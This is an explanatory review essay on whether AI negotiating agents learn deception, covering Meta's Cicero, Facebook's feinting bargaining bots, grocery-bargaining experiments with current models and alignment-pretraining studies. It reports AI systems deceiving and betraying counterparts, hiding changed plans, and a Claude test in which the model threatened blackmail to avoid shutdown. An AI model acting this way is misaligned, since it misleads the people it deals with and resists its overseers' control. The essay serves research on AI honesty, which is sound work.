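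The bad conduct in these experiments may draw on something already in the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all strengthen. When the researchers blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been trained on bad data, the model misbehaved up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how badly aligned its answers will be afterwards. On this account, a few lies in a bargaining dataset could not only teach the model those lies but also strengthen a dishonest character it had already learned from the rest of its training data.

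### Changing the pretraining text

Researchers have to train models from scratch and change only the text to find out whether pretraining supplies such a character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, some involving deception.

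| Text in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios that the added documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones changed the models' choices in scenarios the documents did not cover. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Tice and colleagues suggest that such documents teach more than removing the subject would, because a model that has never read about a temptation has no example of anyone resisting it. If the same holds for bargaining, records of people who kept a costly promise could be more useful to a developer than records with the betrayals deleted.

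All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training corrects a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly. However, the models were small, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is far easier than negotiating. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect models against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned those models on bad examples.

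Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has offered a similar explanation for a failure in its own tests. In a test set at a fictional company, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes Anthropic as believing that the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This is a company's judgement about its own product, and is weaker evidence than training matched models from scratch. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also reports that stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour in tests quite unlike the stories.

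The experiments by Tice and colleagues varied only text about AI systems, whereas bargaining records are about people. A model told that it is an AI assistant may apply a story about a treacherous robot to itself more readily than a story about a treacherous person.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on honest negotiations and another on deceptive negotiations over the same goods, then have both bargain over something new. No such experiment seems to have been published. Suitable material exists, however. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a collection of 100,000 reasoning traces from language models, half honest and half deceptive, including some about car sales and claims about outside offers. The researchers used the traces to find the point at which a model commits to deceiving.

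The closest study is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), in which researchers fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on selfish choices in economic games and another on moral ones. The two versions behaved differently, but the selfish one still often proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish player has good reason to offer an equal split if it expects the other to reject a low offer. Because the researchers computed the training choices from formulas, the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference from examples, but not what they would learn from people's actual bargaining.

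### Whether honour is copied too

If agents learn people's tricks by copying these records, they should learn people's scruples too, including keeping a promise when they would gain by breaking it. The records described so far support this hopeful argument, since honest messages far outnumber lies in them. The results of Tice and colleagues also give it some support, since good examples changed their models more than bad ones did.

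In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI would not acquire human honour. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable, they write, but its benefits come late, and natural selection has trouble producing creatures that keep their word only when reputation is at stake. It was easier for evolution to produce a general distaste for lying and cheating, which is why people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI, a different process, would produce the same shortcut. They expect an AI to get the useful effects of honour in some other way, for instance by keeping its word when that serves its goals.

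This argument is stronger for an agent that learns from reward alone, because such an agent would have to learn to act honourably without examples. An agent trained to copy the records has examples of people acting honourably, and its score depends on matching them. But it can match honest messages without having an honest person's reasons for sending them. It might learn to keep promises, or it might learn to write what a promise-keeper would write, and these could lead to different behaviour in situations that the records don't cover. The two sides disagree mainly about how far copied conduct carries over to such situations.

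Anthropic's results partly support both sides. Training Claude on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve its behaviour in a separate assessment, as one would expect if the model had learned only surface features. Training on the stories and the documents about Claude's principles did improve its behaviour on unfamiliar tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. Their prediction that deals will fail is about a superintelligence, which nobody could punish for breaking its word. For the bargaining agents companies can deploy now, the concession matters more. However, these agents don't simply copy people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining predict human behaviour better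 than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, although the average differences are small. Post-training may therefore weaken some of what a model copied from people, good or bad.

The symmetry argument also has a weakness that applies even without superintelligence. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people have often failed to act honourably toward much weaker parties, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. An AI that copies people accurately would reproduce what they did in each kind of situation, including how they treated those who could not hold them to their word. It could therefore be honest with its equals and still cheat the weak, as the people it learned from did.

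## Cicero, an agent trained on 40,000 recorded negotiation games

Cicero is the most direct past test of whether an agent that learns from human negotiation learns to deceive. Meta's researchers tried to make it honest, but they trained it on *Diplomacy* games in which people had lied to and attacked their allies. In 2022 they entered it in an online league without telling the other players it was an AI.

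Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, used 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Players talked to each other in 40,408 of these games and sent 12,901,662 messages, or about 320 a game. In the twelve games studied by Peskov and colleagues, players said that 4.5% of their messages were lies. If the webDiplomacy players lied at the same rate, the training data held roughly 580,000 lies.

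### Relabelling the lies

Cicero writes its messages with a language model that has 2.7 billion parameters. Meta trained this model further to predict each message in the recorded games from the conversation so far, the board and the sender's skill rating. With only these inputs, it would have copied people's lies.

Meta therefore added another input, called an intent. This is the set of orders that the sender and the recipient would most likely give if nobody sent any more messages. During a game, a planner could supply the intent and the model would write a message to match. But the game records don't contain intents, so the researchers had to infer one for each message.

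Cicero's developers could have paired each message with the orders that the player went on to give, but lies would have distorted the training data. Suppose England promises to support France's move into Belgium and then takes Belgium for itself. The training example would pair a friendly promise with an attack, and the model would learn that players who plan an attack write friendly promises.

Instead, the researchers trained a separate model to infer orders from conversations, and left out the turns in which the player had probably lied. To find these turns, they had a model estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was at the start of the next one, and they removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). In most of the remaining examples, players did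 what they had said they would do. A model trained on these examples would label England's false promise with the support England offered, not the attack.

The researchers checked the model's labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The labels included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 93% when the researchers kept the suspected lies in the model's training data. Complaints miss the lies that nobody discovered, but a few of these would do little harm because the labelling model only had to learn what messages normally mean.

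The lies stayed in the dialogue model's training data, but with its new label, each became an example of an honest message for a different plan. Meta used the "truthful" subset of the data to train only the labelling model, although Park and colleagues say that Meta trained Cicero on that subset.

### What the honesty mechanism covered

During a game, the planner chose Cicero's orders for the current turn, and the dialogue model wrote messages based on those orders. A message about the current turn should therefore have matched Cicero's plan at the time of sending. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this design maximised honesty but had drawbacks. Cicero could reveal an attack to its target, and hostile plans gave the dialogue model unfamiliar inputs, because people who are about to attack seldom say so.

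The planner did not choose orders for later turns. To save time, Cicero filled those in with a model that predicted what people would be discussing at that point. If Cicero promised to stay out of a province next year, it had no plan for that year that the promise could match or contradict. Many of the most important promises in *Diplomacy*, such as alliances and demilitarised zones, cover several turns.

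An intent also covered only the sender and the recipient. If Cicero and Germany agreed that Germany would attack England, the German attack would not appear in the intent for Cicero's messages to England.

Cicero's messages did not always match its plan, even for the current turn. Expert players judged unfiltered messages for 126 game situations and found that 93% were consistent with the plan. For messages generated without intents or information about the board, 76% were consistent.

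Cicero then ran its messages through several filters. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and another check rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 conflicted with the plan. The plan check rejected 65% of those and 24% of the others. At those rates, about one in every hundred messages that passed would still have contradicted the plan.

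One filter scored messages by how they would affect Cicero's own results. Cicero wrote eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would play after reading each one, and calculated its expected score if it then carried out its plan. If the candidates differed enough, it threw out the worst three and picked at random from the rest. Brown and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. They wanted to keep Cicero from leaking its plans, and compared an agent that does so to a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors.

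The value filter chose among eight candidate messages according to what the recipient would do after reading them. All eight were supposed to reflect Cicero's real plan, so the filter was not writing lies. But if Cicero was about to attack Germany, the filter would tend to choose a remark about Italy over a message that hinted at the attack. If Cicero had promised Germany peace ten minutes earlier, that remark would help maintain Germany's false belief that the peace would hold.

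### The price of a betrayal

Cicero could also have chosen its moves by copying people, but a model that only copies is easy to trick. In one test position, a model trained only to imitate players gave a 94% probability to England moving an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium. England had never agreed to this, but the model then gave the move to Belgium an 85% probability. In the recorded games, people usually thanked each other for agreements they had made.

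Meta's planning method, piKL, combines copying with a search for good moves. It assumes that each player wants a high expected score but loses something by departing from what people usually do. The probability of an action a is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a in this position after this conversation, Q(a) is the expected score from choosing it, and λ is the anchor strength. (The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.) Whenever an action's expected score rises by λ, its odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If λ is large, the player behaves much like the people in the records, and if λ is small, the player goes for the highest score.

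Cicero used this rule to predict the other players. For its own move it chose the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is the expected score of a against the play it had predicted.

To see what this means for betrayal, suppose that Cicero can either keep a promise or break it, and that people in this position break it 5% of the time. Cicero breaks the promise if

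u(break) + λ log 0.05 > u(keep) + λ log 0.95,

which means that the gain from breaking it must exceed λ · log(0.95/0.05), or 0.003 · ln 19. This is about 0.009.

The scores are shares of the final result, so the maximum is 1 and the average over seven players is 1/7, or about 0.143. A gain of 0.009 is therefore about 6% of an average score. In the league, a player's share was proportional to the square of their final number of supply centres. If six players hold five centres each and the seventh holds four, a player with five who takes a centre from another player with five raises their share from 15.1% to 21.4%, a gain of about 0.064. For Cicero, a 14% chance of finishing with one extra centre would have been enough to justify breaking the promise.

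| How often people betray in the position | Gain needed at λ = 0.003 | Gain needed at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.009 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.69 |

With λ at 0.1, Cicero would have broken the promise only for a gain of 0.29, twice the average score, so it would have betrayed an ally only when doing so nearly decided the game. With λ at 0.003, even a nearly universal human reluctance to betray has little effect. If people betray in one case in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the gain Cicero needs rises only from 0.009 to 0.021, or about a third of a centre. In practice, Cicero might never have considered a very rare move, because it compared only 35 sets of orders for each player, chosen mainly for being likely.

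In positions where an exact copy of the players would betray one time in twenty, Cicero would always betray if the gain exceeded 0.009 and never otherwise. The human records still affect its choice, but they now determine how large the gain must be for Cicero to betray, rather than how often it betrays.

A promise affected the gain Cicero needed to betray an ally only through τ. If people betray an ally 20% of the time without a promise and 5% of the time after one, the promise raises that gain from 0.004 to 0.009. The increase of about 0.005 is equivalent to 7% of a supply centre. Brown and colleagues say that the small λ made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its messages when several actions had similar expected scores, which fits these numbers.

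Cicero expected other players to be more loyal than it was itself. To predict their moves, it used six values of λ spread between 0.001 and 0.3. Cicero would carry out a betrayal that gained 0.05, but in the simple two-option example it would expect another player to do the same only about 54% of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately gave Cicero more freedom in its own moves so that it could depart from the most common human choice when that choice was poor.

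The expected scores came from a value function, a model that estimates how well each player will do from the current position. (*Should I Trust You?* later used it to detect deceptive offers.) Meta trained it by self-play in games without messages, with a penalty for departing from human play. It could learn that neighbours tend to strike back after an attack, but without messages it could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game.

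### How an honest message becomes false

Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest plan at the end of the turn. Suppose it plans to support England's move into Belgium and tells England so. Germany then offers a better deal, and Cicero now plans to take Belgium itself. The message to England was accurate when Cicero sent it but is false by the end of the turn.

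A considerate person who changed their mind would tell England, but nothing in Cicero's design required this. The value filter would tend to discard any message that revealed the new plan, because it would let England defend itself and so lower Cicero's expected score. England would still be relying on the old promise. By the definitions used here, this is a broken commitment and a betrayal, and it also becomes deception by omission once Cicero keeps talking to England while hiding the change.

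The league's short turns made matters worse. To answer quickly, Meta ran each conversation on a separate machine. Each machine restarted its work when the player in its conversation wrote, but not when anyone else did. Cicero could therefore send England a message based on a plan that had already changed because of Germany's latest message. Brown and colleagues describe such messages as slightly stale.

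### Results in the league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Planning made Cicero far stronger than imitation alone did. In simulated games, one Cicero playing against six agents that only imitated people scored 32.0%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. One imitation agent playing against six copies of Cicero scored 4.5%.

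Cicero did not cooperate as well as people did. An order supporting another player's move helps only if that player makes the move. Cicero gave or received 2.6 successful supports of this kind per game, while its human opponents averaged 3.5. If Cicero had played the orders it planned before each turn's conversation, the figure would have been 2.1, so talking added only about one successful support every two games.

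### Meta's claim of honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance while keeping Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Other statements from the team went further. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team likewise wrote that Cicero might not do what it had discussed, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

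Andrew Goff, a leading *Diplomacy* player who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". He said that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly, even about an attack on the player who asked.

The published simulations don't settle Goff's claim that honesty improved performance. When the researchers removed the intents and all the filters, Cicero's score against six imitation agents rose slightly, from 32.0% to 35.5%, and its score against six full versions of Cicero hardly changed. But Brown and colleagues warn that these simulations are poor tests of how a message's content affects play. The imitation agents responded mainly to the number of messages they received, and the copies of Cicero barely responded to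 extra messages at all. Goff may have based the claim on games against people during development.

### The transcripts that Park and colleagues found

Park and colleagues read transcripts from Cicero's games and concluded that Meta's claim was wrong. Lewis's explanation, that Cicero sometimes changes its plans, fits some of the cases they present much better than others.

Park and colleagues call one case premeditated deception. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and mentioned that England thought it had French support. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain the case, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the alliance with England.

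Replanning could produce this sequence only if Cicero's plan switched to defending England just before the promise and back to the attack soon afterwards. This is possible, since the plan could change with every message, but the timing would be a remarkable coincidence.

The limits of the intents are a more likely explanation. An intent is a list of orders, so it cannot express a conditional promise to help "if anyone invades". The intent for messages to England would also omit the invasion if Germany's units were to carry it out. The dialogue model could then write a reassuring promise that contradicted none of the orders in its input, and the filters would have been unlikely to reject it. Researchers could check whether this happened with a log of the intents behind each message, but not from a transcript of the messages alone.

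Whichever explanation is right, England acquired a false belief that helped Cicero, and Park and colleagues define deception by such results. The word "premeditated" is harder to justify, because Cicero had no component that planned a series of messages to win a player's trust and then exploit it. The closest component was the value filter, which estimated how the recipient would respond to one message at a time.

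In another case, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Replanning easily explains this. The agreement covered future turns for which Cicero had made no plans, and after any message it could choose to attack if the expected gain was large enough, even without an offer from Germany. Still, an ally can rely little on a promise that may lapse after the next message.

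Replanning also explains why Cicero, as Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero's planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the message is not good evidence that it did. The intents contained only orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations of its own actions among the things Cicero could not control well. The dialogue model had learned how people justify an attack to the victim.

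In the last case, Cicero made a false claim about itself rather than its plans. Its servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often discussed theirs. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this, but the girlfriend reply got through. The excuse was false when Cicero sent it, though the person who first wrote one like it may well have been telling the truth.

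Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Meta wanted players to think Cicero was human. WebDiplomacy told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta waited until the experiment ended to tell them that Cicero had been in their games. Meta expected that players who knew would try to identify the program and treat it differently.

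These cases refute the stronger claim that Cicero would never backstab an ally, at least in the sense that matters to the ally. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it was "largely honest", because Park and colleagues don't report how many messages were deceptive or compare Cicero with the human players, and the North Sea and demilitarised-zone cases come from the same game.

### Counting broken promises

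*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) provides the missing comparison. Its researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they would face an AI. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned orders. They marked the messages they sent as true, false or neutral, and flagged any they received that they thought were lies.

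Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. The researchers counted its broken promises by training a parser to turn messages into statements about moves, then comparing those statements with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
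| Person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke their word to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its word to them. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages as a human player, so the number of times each broke their word per game was almost equal, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for a human player.

The parser's errors complicate this comparison. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it had flagged and found eight more it had missed. If the parser raised false alarms at the same rate for everyone, it would have raised more for Cicero, which wrote more. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 0.7 broken commitments per game for Cicero and 1.4 for a human player. This supports the researchers' conclusion that people were more deceptive, although the correction rests on few confirmed cases.

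The method compares statements about specific moves with the orders for the same turn, so it is also best at finding the kind of broken promise that Cicero's design was best at preventing. It misses false offers of alliance, such as when a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to work with it. Human players often lied this way, so their true rate is probably higher than the table suggests. But the method also misses much of what Park and colleagues objected to, such as Cicero's promise to defend England if somebody invaded. The counts therefore show that Cicero mostly did what it said it would do in the current turn, but not that it was a reliable ally over a whole game.

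The players' labels cover only human lies, since Cicero could not mark its messages. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. The researchers report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so a fairer comparison is the share of messages to each kind of recipient, which is 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people. A message to Cicero was thus more than two and a half times as likely to be marked as a lie. The researchers suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

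The labels also suggest that changing one's mind is a common human excuse. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In one exchange, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. France may have meant it at the time, which is the defence Lewis offered for Cicero.

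Players nevertheless trusted Cicero less. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty, because players correctly identified only five of the lies people told each other. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself by mistake, and a player who knows that some opponents are programs could easily take a contradiction for a lie.

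Cicero was also less persuasive than people. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful when the player who received it made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9%. Cicero still won nearly every game, which suggests that it won mostly through tactics.

To test this, the researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven players could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others they could discuss only moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. Players who could discuss only moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than those who sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Players gained 2.8 more as France than as Russia.

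The content of Cicero's messages therefore made no measurable difference when it played copies of itself. It may matter more against people, who can take offence or offer help in return. The researchers planned further games in which Cicero could talk to its human opponents only about moves. If it still won about as often, that would be stronger evidence that it did not need to deceive people to beat them.

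## What rewarding good deals adds

Cicero's planner searched for high scores, but the model that wrote its messages was trained only to imitate people. Other researchers have applied the reward to the messages themselves, which makes the human records matter less. An imitator lies often only if the people in the records did, but an agent trained on profit can learn to lie often by trying a lie occasionally and finding that it raises its profit.

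### Why private limits invite misstatement

Suppose a rice buyer and seller each know their own limit but not the other's. They name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's limit is $2.00, and the seller honestly names his limit of $1.00. If the buyer is honest too, they trade at $1.50. If she names $1.20 instead, they trade at $1.10. Every cent she takes off her bid saves her half a cent, as long as she doesn't go below the seller's price. The seller has the same reason to name a price above his limit.

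When both sides do this, they miss some good deals. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how many in 1983. If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between $1.00 and $2.00, then in the equilibrium they found, a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c name

bid = (2/3)v + 5/12 and ask = (2/3)c + 7/12,

provided that they have any chance of trading. A buyer with a limit of 1.60 bids 1.48, and a seller with a limit of 1.40 asks 1.52. They don't trade, although any price between 1.40 and 1.60 would leave both better off. Deals happen only when the limits are at least 0.25 apart, and the two sides together lose about 16% of the possible gains.

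A better rule can't fully solve this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, in a theorem that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite, that no voluntary rule can both make honesty each side's best policy and produce every worthwhile trade. The theorem applies when the two sides' ranges of possible limits overlap, so that nobody knows beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile, and when no outsider puts in money.

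The last condition is there because an outsider's money could remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the buyer pays whatever limit the seller states, and the seller receives whatever limit the buyer states. Neither can get a better price by misstating their own limit, so both may as well be honest. But if the buyer's limit is 2.00 and the seller's is 1.00, the buyer pays 1.00 and the seller receives 2.00, so an outsider has to supply the missing dollar.

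The theorem doesn't imply that bargainers will lie. A buyer can hide her limit by bidding low, because a bid is an offer, not a claim about her limit. It also matters whether the ranges of buyers' and sellers' limits overlap. In the grocery market that Miceli-Barone and colleagues built, rice sellers' limits never exceed $2.10 and buyers' limits never fall below it, so a fixed price of $2.10 would suit every pair and nobody would gain by misstating a limit. The agents haggled instead, so the price again depended on what each side claimed and offered.

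Reward training turns an incentive to misstate into a habit if the misstatement works often enough. The rice buyer earns 0.50 from an honest split and 0.80 if the seller believes her invented offer. If he catches her with probability c and walks away, inventing the offer pays when

0.80 × (1 − c) > 0.50,

or when c is below 37.5%. Against sellers that gullible, training will make the invention more frequent, however rare it was to begin with, provided that the agent sometimes tries it.

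### The feint over worthless books

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Facebook's researchers reported that negotiating models trained with rewards had learned to deceive. Two players divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Together the items were worth ten points to each player, but neither knew how much the other valued each item. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people hired online. They then had it bargain with a fixed copy of the imitation model and rewarded it for the points it won.

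They also tried applying the reward while the model was choosing what to say. With this method, called rollouts, the model drafted ten messages, simulated five possible endings of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

The researchers print the full dialogue of one feint by a model that used both methods. To the model, the two hats were worth five points each, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It opened by offering the ball in return for everything else, as if it wanted the books. When the person refused, the model replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed and got six points, while the model got ten, the most it could get.

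It is unclear whether the imitation model feinted before the reward stage. The researchers mention many feints but don't count them by model, and they don't report checking the imitation model for them. They note that people in the training data were generally honest, so a model that only copied them would rarely choose a deceptive message. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk, Lewis also says that the imitation model can't go beyond human strategies, whereas rollouts can. The slides include a second deceptive dialogue but don't identify the model that produced it.

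Facebook's announcement of *Deal or No Deal?* describes the feint both as a tactic people regularly use and as something the bot discovered. According to a Quartz article reposted by Stare Into The Lights My Pretties as *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie*, the company wasn't sure whether the system had learned the feint from the human negotiators or found it by chance.

The only feint that can be traced to a particular model therefore came after the reward stage, but this doesn't show that the imitation model never feinted. One version used rollouts without reinforcement learning. All ten of its drafts came from the imitation model, so any feint it made used messages the imitation model could have sent by itself. Asking for nearly everything and then settling for less is also an ordinary way to haggle, and a model could do it without planning the later concession.

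The game records what each item is worth to each player, so researchers could settle much of this by counting how often the people, the imitation model and the rewarded models each asked for items worth nothing to them and later gave those items up.

The scores show more clearly what the reward changed.

| Model | Points against the imitation model | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
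|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 93% | 5.2 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

The model that used both methods did very well against the partner it had practised on, which gave in too easily. Against people, it earned 8.0 points per deal, compared with 6.2 for the model that had only copied them. But it scored slightly less overall, because people often chose to get nothing rather than give in to it. The people's average score fell from 5.8 points to 4.2.

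The reward also taught the models to make efficient deals more often, which is useful to both sides. In an efficient deal, neither side could have gained without the other losing. Of the deals people reached with the imitation model, 66% were efficient, compared with 82% for the model that used both methods.

### Untrained models in the grocery market

Current language models often mislead the other side when they bargain, even before anyone trains them to make a profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models each bargain against a copy of itself over ten cheap grocery items. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and wrote a message. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's.

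The researchers compared four conditions, in which both sides, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range the limit came from. Each model played 80 trials per condition, and at least 97.5% of the trials in every condition ended in a deal.

GPT-5.2, itself one of the five models, was given both sides' true limits and judged the conversations. It rated the honesty of informed agents from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The table shows the two conditions in which one side had an information advantage.

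| Model | Honesty, informed seller | Honesty, informed buyer | Surplus won by informed seller | Surplus won by informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 42% | 35% |

Scores this close to 1 mean that the agents usually made misleading claims but rarely lied outright. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 is neutral. The informed side got less than half of the surplus in all ten cases, although standard theory predicts that it will take most of it.

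Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side's opening price, which pulled the final price towards it. One trial, in which neither side knew the other's limit, suggests why uninformed agents open so boldly. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller asked $3.20 for a loaf of bread, after writing in its private notes that it would open near the top of the buyer's possible range. The buyer's real limit was $2.64. A seller who knew that would have had little reason to ask for more, so this one probably opened higher because it didn't know the limit.

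The same seller then misled the buyer. Its minimum price was $1.32, but it wrote that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The bread sold for $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. The judge scored the seller's honesty at 0.

The averages don't show that misleading claims are unprofitable. The experiment varied what the agents knew, not how honest they were, so the informed agents might have done even worse without their claims. Comparing the models doesn't help either, because each model bargained with itself and nearly always reached a deal, so its average profit had to be about half the surplus, however honest it was. A better test would be to instruct some informed agents to be honest and compare their prices with those of the other informed agents.

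### Training on profit

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to increase its profit. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing. The model bargained 16 times over each scenario, and its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The training ranked the 16 attempts by reward and made the choices in the better ones more likely. A weak penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour. The anchor in Cicero's planner did the same more strongly. The researchers used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which limit large updates in different ways.

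They trained either the buyer or the seller and left the other side unchanged. The trained side knew both sides' limits, and the other side knew only its own. These are the changes in that condition, with prices and profits as shares of the surplus.

| Trained side and method | Price moved in its favour by | Change in its profit | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
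| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training for profit made all four agents stronger and less honest, but the least honest one gained the least. The CISPO seller raised prices more than the GRPO seller did, but its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

The CISPO seller's average price was also above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer had been gaining 63% of the surplus, but now it lost about 3% on average, although it could have walked away and lost nothing. The seller had trained with a buyer that accepted prices above its own limit. That buyer was harmed, but the seller might not have learned to charge so much if it had trained with a more careful one.

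It is less clear what the honesty scores measure. In one comparison, the original model offers salt at $5.50 and writes that it is happy to offer a fair price, and the judge gives it a 2. After training, the model offers the salt at $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and writes that it wants a fair price for both parties. The judge gives it a 0. The wording is almost the same, and the main difference is the price.

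Miceli-Barone and colleagues say the failure is in the offers rather than the language, so the score may have fallen partly because the agent became greedier, not because it told more lies. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained only the buyer with GRPO, the unchanged seller's honesty score also fell by 0.11 in one condition.

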